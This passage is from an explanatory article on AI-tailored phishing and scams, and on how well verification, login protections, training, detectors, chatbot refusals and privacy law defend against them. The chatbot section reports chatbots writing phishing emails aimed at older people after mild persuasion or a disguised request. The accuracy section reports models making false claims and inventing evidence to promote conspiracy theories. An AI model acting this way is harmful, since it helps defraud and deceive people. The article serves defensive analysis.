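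The result suggests that a scammer could automate a long deception at least some of the time, and that the choice of model matters. It doesn't show whether a real person would have believed the messages, or whether tailoring them would have helped.

### Deceptions that would suit almost anyone

Many current scams don't depend on knowing the victim. Microsoft described several campaigns from 2026 that used the names of popular AI products as bait. In one, scammers sent up to 100,000 emails in a day claiming that the recipient needed to update the payment method for a ChatGPT subscription. Another reached more than 2,000 organizations with a false warning that the recipient had broken the rules for using Claude.

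So many people use chatbots that these AI-themed pretexts will suit some recipients by chance, as a notice about an undelivered parcel would. The Claude campaign may have improved those odds by concentrating on technology companies, which made up 56% of its targets, but doing so requires no research on individuals. The AI theme also doesn't establish that AI wrote the scams. Microsoft says that ordinary pretexts such as invoices and delivery alerts remain effective and common.

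A campaign can also be well timed without being tailored. When the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a new model in April 2026, scammers put up a fake download page within hours, and Microsoft recorded the first victim about four hours later. The victims were already looking for the model, so the scammers didn't have to find out who was interested.

AI deception can do serious harm without being tailored to its victim. In a Brazilian case reported in IBTimes UK's *AI 'Dream Woman' With 300,000 Followers Draws a Lonely Bricklayer* (2026), a 49-year-old man sold everything he owned and traveled 2,000 km to meet a woman who existed only in AI-made videos. He was the third man in six months to travel to Belo Horizonte to meet an AI-made "farm girlfriend".

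The case clearly involved AI, but all 300,000 followers could see the videos, so they weren't made for him. They may still have suited him very well. Someone who makes videos of an attractive farmer can expect lonely men who like the idea of country life to find them. Social media feeds make this more likely by showing people more of what they already watch. The deceiver then gets some of the benefit of tailoring without knowing anything about the victim.

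The table compares these cases:

| Case | Type of evidence | AI use | Tailoring to individuals | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake editors | Real scam | Very likely | Yes | Several writers lost money |
| Fake agents with short emails | Real scam | Likely | Very little | Unknown |
| State-linked phishing | Companies' records | Yes | To experts or activists, in some cases | Unknown |
| AISI's test | Real targets during a test | Yes | To their role in the project | The maintainer refused |
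| WIRED's test | Demonstration | Yes | Yes | No victim |
| Simulated romance scams | Demonstration | Yes | Unclear | No victim |
| Fake ChatGPT and Claude notices | Real scam | Not established | No | Unknown |
| Brazilian bricklayer | Real case | Yes | No | He sold his belongings and traveled 2,000 km |

Only the fake-editor scams combine clear tailoring, probable AI use and known victims. Such scams could be common elsewhere and go unnoticed, because authors have someone who collects and publishes the emails they receive, and most other groups don't. If a scammer sent tailored emails to gardeners or amateur musicians, each recipient would see one plausible message and might never learn that hundreds of others had received something similar.

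### Where Microsoft's 54% comes from

The most widely repeated figure on the success of AI phishing could be mistaken for a measure of real attacks. Microsoft's summary of its 2025 *Digital Defense Report* gives a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails, a 4.5-fold increase. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* also quotes the baseline, a 12% click rate for "standard attempts".

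These figures almost certainly come from the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, not a new measurement. Both percentages match, and Microsoft cites their study for an estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The 54% comes from a study of 101 volunteers, not from the roughly 5 billion emails Microsoft screens each day.

The figure also changed meaning as it spread. In the experiment, human experts did as well as the AI, and the 12% was only for the control email, so it can't represent everything that human scammers write. Yet PC Gamer's headline says that people fall for AI phishing 4.5 times as often as for human phishing.

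All the sources that report the figure depend on the same few dozen clicks, so someone who reads about it in several places may mistakenly think that several sources confirm it.

### Estimates of how much phishing uses AI

Other estimates are vaguer. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* refers to "mounting signals" that a significant proportion of phishing attacks use AI. This is believable because LLMs are cheap and write well. But a scammer can use one just to correct the grammar of a generic email, so the use of AI doesn't show that an attack was tailored.

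Microsoft reports that attacks on user accounts rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and suggests that this may reflect the growing use of AI to write convincing messages. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because more than 97% of the attacks from April to June were attempts to guess passwords, which don't involve a message. At that share, if attacks rose from 100 to 132, fewer than four of the 132 would be anything other than password guessing, so better messages could explain fewer than four of the 32 extra attacks.

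The calculation is rough because the two figures cover different periods and may count attacks differently. Password guessing is also easy to automate and usually fails, so it makes up a larger share of attempts than of successful break-ins. Microsoft found that 28% of the breaches it investigated had started with phishing or other manipulation of people. Deception therefore matters a good deal more than the 97% suggests, but the 28% includes both generic and tailored messages, whether or not AI wrote them.

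### Why fraud totals don't settle the question

Estimates of total losses to fraud are enormous. Among Microsoft's references is a report by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance that puts the amount stolen worldwide at over $1 trillion in 12 months. It is tempting to treat growth in such totals as a measure of what AI has done, but the total depends on several things at once:

total losses = messages delivered × share that succeed × average loss

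The invented figures below show how different changes can produce the same total:

| What changes | Messages delivered | Share that succeed | Average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Scammers send more messages | 2 million | 0.1% | $1,000 | $2 million |
| Tailoring makes messages more convincing | 1 million | 0.2% | $1,000 | $2 million |
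| Scammers find richer victims | 1 million | 0.1% | $2,000 | $2 million |
| Tailoring helps, but filters improve | 500,000 | 0.2% | $1,000 | $1 million |

Any of the three changes that lead to $2 million could cause losses to double, but only one of them supports the view that tailoring makes deception far more effective. AI could be responsible for all three, so even proof that AI had caused the increase wouldn't establish whether that view is right or whether AI mainly makes attacks cheap. Steady losses wouldn't show that tailoring is useless, because better filters could be hiding its effect.

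Victims' reports can't establish how common tailored AI deception is. Someone who has lost money to a fake editor knows that the email discussed their book, but not whether an AI model wrote it or how many other people received similar emails. Many victims never report their losses, so reported totals can rise simply because more victims report them.

To measure the effect of tailoring, researchers would need to know how many people received tailored and generic versions of a similar scam, and how many in each group paid. The fake agents come close to creating these conditions because they send some authors an email about their own book and others a generic one. An email provider could count how many of its users received each version and how many replied. A reply doesn't mean that someone paid, and scammers may choose different authors for the two versions, but the targets would be real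 people who hadn't agreed to take part in a study or received any warning.

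## Which defenses still work when a message fits its target

Defenses can still work against a tailored message if they check something its wording can't change, such as whether the supposed sender really sent it or which website is asking for a password. Defenses that rely on the message looking wrong, because of a spelling mistake or an unlikely story, weaken as better tailoring removes those signs.

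Readers are already poor at judging emails by appearance. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, people rated AI-written phishing emails slightly less suspicious than the genuine emails shown alongside them (2.75 against 3.11 out of 5). The genuine emails were two-decade-old office mail from the Enron collection and may look odd to a stranger. Still, sorting these emails by how suspicious they seemed would not have helped identify the phishing.

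### Checking with the supposed sender

The simplest check is to contact the supposed sender through a channel the recipient already trusts. Someone who gets an unexpected request from a colleague can phone them, and a writer can call the publisher where an editor claims to work. Knowing a lot about the recipient doesn't help a deceiver answer these calls, provided the phone number comes from somewhere other than the message.

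Contacting the supposed sender separately works best against messages that borrow a real person's name, the kind that succeeded so often at Indiana University. A phone call is safer than an email, because an attacker who has taken over a colleague's email account can reply from it. Checking is harder when the message comes from a stranger. If an unknown company offers the cyclist a tour of the Pyrenees, she has no trusted number to call, and the company's website may be fake too.

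The main weakness is that people seldom check. Participants in *It's the deceiver and the receiver* knew they had to tell phishing from genuine email, but chose to seek more information for only 8% of the phishing emails and 7% of the genuine ones. *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024) reports that some people respond unsafely even after correctly identifying an email as phishing, and recommends making safe ways of checking easier to use.

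An employer can help by always making certain requests through the same channel. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* were already suspicious of requests that arrived through the wrong channel, and the study recommends that training focus on verification and reporting. If a company asks staff to confirm account details only in its internal portal, staff can ignore any email asking for those details, however well it describes their work.

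### Protecting logins and payments

A password manager stores each password with the web address it belongs to, and offers to fill it in only at that address. If the cyclist follows a link to a perfect copy of her club's login page, the page may fool her, but the manager won't offer her password because the address is different. This matters because LLMs can now copy websites. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) asked 40 AI coding agents to imitate a real site. None refused, and some of OpenAI's models produced close copies.

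The cyclist can still bypass this protection by copying the password into the page herself, perhaps because she thinks the manager is broken. Two-factor authentication limits the damage by requiring a second proof of identity, often a code sent to a phone. But a fake page can collect the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds. Passkeys and hardware security keys prevent this because the browser ties each login response to the address of the site that requested it. The real site rejects a response meant for the fake one.

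According to HR Dive, researchers who ran a large study of phishing training recommended two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct domains. Neither helps when the victim willingly sends money or a confidential document.

Payment controls can stop some losses even after a message has deceived its target. One volunteer in Reuters' phishing test, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had earlier given his card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed delivery fees, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. This single case can't show how often banks catch such payments.

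Delaying a payment gives the victim time to talk to someone, and the bank time to stop the transfer before a money mule passes the funds on. It helps most when the deceiver relies on urgency. Writers who have corresponded with a fake editor for weeks may be just as convinced a day later. Delays also inconvenience honest customers, so banks have reason to limit them to unusual payments, such as a large transfer to a new recipient.

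### What training achieves

The best evidence on training comes from UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed eight months of simulated phishing sent to more than 19,500 of its employees. The hospital system randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Anyone in a training group who clicked a link saw a lesson, while people in the control group saw only an error page.

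Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% interval, 5.0% to 13.7%). On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower with training than without it. The choice of email mattered far more:

| Subject of the email | Clicked without training | Clicked with training, range across four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
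| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Training made almost no difference to how often the most successful email, about vacation policy, fooled employees. Nobody had tailored it to individuals, but nearly every employee cares about vacation and expects to hear about it from their employer. This gives little reason to expect training to work better against a message tailored to one person.

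Part of the explanation is that few people used the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Among employees assigned interactive lessons, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking later. They may have been more careful to begin with, although Ho and colleagues point out that completing a non-interactive lesson brought no such benefit. Lessons about the specific email an employee had clicked on were not consistently more effective than general ones. Employees who had recently completed the hospital's compulsory annual security course were no less likely to click.

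*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result. In a program covering more than 1,300 employees, the share of simulated attacks that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last three months. But the whole workforce took part, so there was no untrained comparison group. Click rates at the hospital varied from under 2% to over 30% depending on the email, so a change of emails alone could produce a fall this large.

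The content of training may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Jensen, Dinger and colleagues that compared training in rules for spotting phishing with training in mindfulness, which encourages people to pause and think about the request in a message. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely to fall for a simulated attack than either the group that learned rules or an untrained group. A habit of pausing doesn't depend on finding a mistake in the message, so it should work better against tailored messages.

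### Distrust of genuine messages

Trainers could warn people that scammers now mention a recipient's interests, but genuine senders do too. On the Bayesian account, such a warning should make readers less trusting of all messages that match their interests, including honest ones.

Suppose the cyclist gets 1,000 messages about cycling in a year, and 20 of them are deceptive. At first she rejects 5% of the genuine ones and believes half of the deceptive ones. After a warning, she rejects 15% of the genuine ones and believes a quarter of the deceptive ones. These figures are invented.

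| How she treats the messages | Genuine messages rejected | Deceptions believed |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 49 | 10 |
| With more distrust | 147 | 5 |
| With more distrust, but checking before she rejects | 0 | 5 |

Her distrust prevents five deceptions, but she loses 98 more genuine messages, or about 20 for each deception. That is worthwhile if a typical deception would empty her bank account, but not if it would waste ten minutes. Checking avoids that loss, assuming every check gives the right answer, but she has to check 162 messages. At two minutes each, the checks take more than five hours a year. She could save most of that time by checking only messages that ask for money, a password or private information.

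Experiments have found a similar tradeoff. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) tested a task that makes people examine a link before opening it. The task reduced the success rate of phishing emails from 74.5% to 35.0%, but participants also dealt with fewer of the genuine emails, 82.1% compared with 90.6% without the task. With the cyclist's mix of messages, the task would prevent about eight deceptions and leave about 83 more genuine messages unhandled. In a longer follow-up with three times as many genuine emails, phishing succeeded 48.8% of the time with the task and 83.3% without it.

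People can also learn the wrong lesson from training. In *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, which tested training given by a voice assistant, one participant rejected a genuine email from a mayor's office because it used authority, "hence it is phishing". Scammers do exploit authority, but genuine emails can also come from people in authority. Similarly, someone who has learned that scammers mention hobbies could reject a genuine email from a cycling club.

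Defenses against misinformation may also make people doubt accurate information, though researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. After experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) warn in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* that fact-checks and media literacy tips may have this effect. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, a game about fake news made players better at spotting false headlines but increased their distrust by about as much, and they did not become significantly better overall at telling true from false.

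*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a meta-analysis in which training people to recognize manipulation improved their judgment overall. The statement also suggests that some of the added skepticism after training may come from the design of the tests, such as the use of more false items than true ones. But most people probably receive far more genuine messages than tailored deceptions, so even a small rise in distrust could affect many honest senders.

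### Automated detection

Heiding and colleagues asked LLMs to judge whether 381 emails had suspicious intent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails, including all 51 AI-written ones from their experiment, and wrongly flagged none of the genuine emails. But there were only 18 genuine emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 18%. Even at a rate of 1%, a company that receives 10,000 genuine emails a day would have 100 of them flagged.

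Detection varied greatly by model. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the 51 AI-written emails and wrongly flagged 11% of the genuine ones. Claude's stated reason for suspicion was often the sender's address or another detail about the sender, so it might do less well with an email from a colleague's real account.

Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test in *PiMRef*. Their SpearMail dataset contains 14,672 AI-written emails based on the public profiles of 681 researchers. Nearly all the emails mention the person's research area, and 54% mention a specific publication. Liu and colleagues used the dataset to compare existing detectors with their own, PiMRef, but never sent the emails to the researchers. They then reordered the parts of 500 emails to see whether the detectors still recognized them. They measured false alarms on a separate set of 2,103 genuine emails.

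| Detector | SpearMail emails caught | Caught after reordering | Genuine emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, a standard filter | 0.15% | 0% | 0.8% |
| RSpamd, a standard filter | 0.3% | 0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4, judging the email | 76.0% | 47.6% | 9.9% |
| HelpHed, trained on older phishing | 96.3% | 1.6% | 14.6% |
| PiMRef | 86.4% | 81.0% | 1.2% |

Standard filters mostly look for technical oddities, which a properly sent email doesn't have. HelpHed seemed to detect SpearMail emails very well until the researchers changed the order of the text, so it was probably recognizing the emails' layout.

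PiMRef identifies the organization an email's sender claims to represent, looks up its official email domains, and raises an alarm if the sender's address doesn't match and the email asks the reader to do something. A flattering reference to the reader's latest paper doesn't change the result.

The dataset suits this method because every email in it impersonates a real organization, after Liu and colleagues removed 5,758 that named nonexistent ones. A real attacker could invent an organization, and PiMRef would have no official address to compare with the sender's. PiMRef also can't catch messages from an account that an attacker has taken over. In a larger test, most of its false alarms came from honest organizations that send newsletters through another company, and exempting the ten most frequent senders would have removed 86% of them.

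### Why a filter can't judge fit without knowing the reader

An invitation to a cycling trip in the Pyrenees is plausible to someone who rides but not to a colleague who hates exercise. A filter that sees only the text can't distinguish these cases. It may have data on how common such invitations are, but not on whether the recipient has any reason to expect one.

Many false claims would be easy to disprove with the recipient's own records. Liu and colleagues give the examples of a delivery notice for a parcel that doesn't exist and a bill for a service the person never bought. A filter would need access to purchases, bills or a calendar to check such claims, and that access would make the filter a target for attackers too.

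A filter with full access to a person's data could detect that a message mentions a cycling club the person never joined. But if the deceiver got all the facts right, the filter would still have to check the sender, because a good fit doesn't prove that the message is honest.

### Refusals by chatbots

AI companies can also try to stop their models from writing deceptive messages. In 2025, Reuters and Fred Heiding tested six chatbots. Most refused when a reporter openly said the aim was to defraud older people, but all of them complied after mild persuasion or an innocent explanation. The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok refused one request, then complied when given the identical prompt in a new conversation a few minutes later.

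The team sent nine of the resulting emails, written by five chatbots, to 108 older volunteers who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that the volunteers came from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each received one to three emails, and about 11% of the volunteers clicked. The test shows that the chatbots' safeguards failed to prevent emails that worked on some people. It can't show whether AI made the emails more effective, because the reporters had picked the most promising of several dozen emails and no group received emails written by people.

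Chatbots usually have several layers of protection, according to Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI. Filters screen the request, the model is trained to recognize when to refuse, and more filters screen the answer. Willner calls these defenses "deeply imperfect", partly because companies don't want to drive users away by blocking legitimate requests.

Tailored deception is especially hard to block because each step can look like ordinary outreach. Recruiters, fundraisers and conference organizers read about people before writing to them. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker may ask a model only for a friendly, personal invitation and add a harmful link later. In Heiding and colleagues' study, the models never refused to research a target.

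Better instructions can help a safety filter recognize requests for tailored attacks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, three filters with default settings flagged 0%, 12% and 19% of 1,750 malicious requests. After the researchers described the signs of a tailored attack, such as extracting personal details from social media and imitating the target's style, the filters flagged between 84% and 96%. But an honest fundraiser's request might show some of the same signs. The researchers based their harmless requests on ordinary Enron emails, so the study offers little evidence of how often a stricter filter would block legitimate requests for tailored messages.

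AI companies can also look for suspicious patterns across a user's requests and close the account. Anthropic and OpenAI both told Reuters that they ban scammers they detect. The companies face little legal pressure to do more. Reuters reports that a new Texas law makes AI-assisted financial scams a crime but doesn't hold AI providers liable.

### Requiring a model to be accurate

Another approach lets the model persuade but forbids it to lie. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI model that argued either for or against it. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o, and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

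| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of claims that were false when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards trained away | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

Instructing the model to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, with little effect on its power to argue against them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, the model failed to, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect, apparently because it chose facts that pointed to a false conclusion.

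Companies can build this behavior into a model. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, compared with 88% to 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

An accuracy rule would probably be less effective against tailored deception. A model can check a claim about the moon landing against what it has learned, but it can't tell whether its user belongs to the target's cycling club. The crucial lie is usually about the sender, so the model could in good faith write an accurate, well-researched message for a user who intends to misuse it.

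### Models that anyone can download

A company's filters and account bans don't apply to an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. The user can also train the model further to weaken its refusals. At TU Braunschweig, the models ran locally, so no AI company could have noticed an unusual number of requests.

Safeguards in the leading chatbots can still make the best tools harder to misuse. In Malloy and Tegawende's test of website copying, none of the five open-weight Llama models produced a site that ran, while several closed models succeeded every time. Some of the failures may reflect trouble with the programming software rather than a lack of skill, and newer open models may do better. Open models could already write convincing emails, which is much easier than copying a website.

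### Publishing less personal information

People can give attackers less material by posting less, but a small reduction achieves little. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* estimates that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts to understand a target's interests and circumstances, and most of the information appeared in the first five. Even if the cyclist deletes 90% of her 200 public posts, the remaining 20 are more than enough. Making the account private would do more, though friends may still post pictures of her rides.

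The results from TU Braunschweig suggest that if attackers had found nothing about the people there and sent them generic emails instead, the click rate might have fallen by only a little under half. Employers could help by publishing less about who reports to whom, since the most successful email in the study of university staff used that information.

Privacy law gives people some control over organizations that collect their data lawfully. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, organizations need a legal basis for using personal data even when it is public, and people can ask them to delete it in many cases. California's privacy law largely exempts information that people have made public themselves, such as an open social media post, but the state's Delete Act lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers. Deletion requests can reduce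 what a stranger can buy or find, but they don't remove copies that criminals already hold, and scammers are unlikely to honor them.
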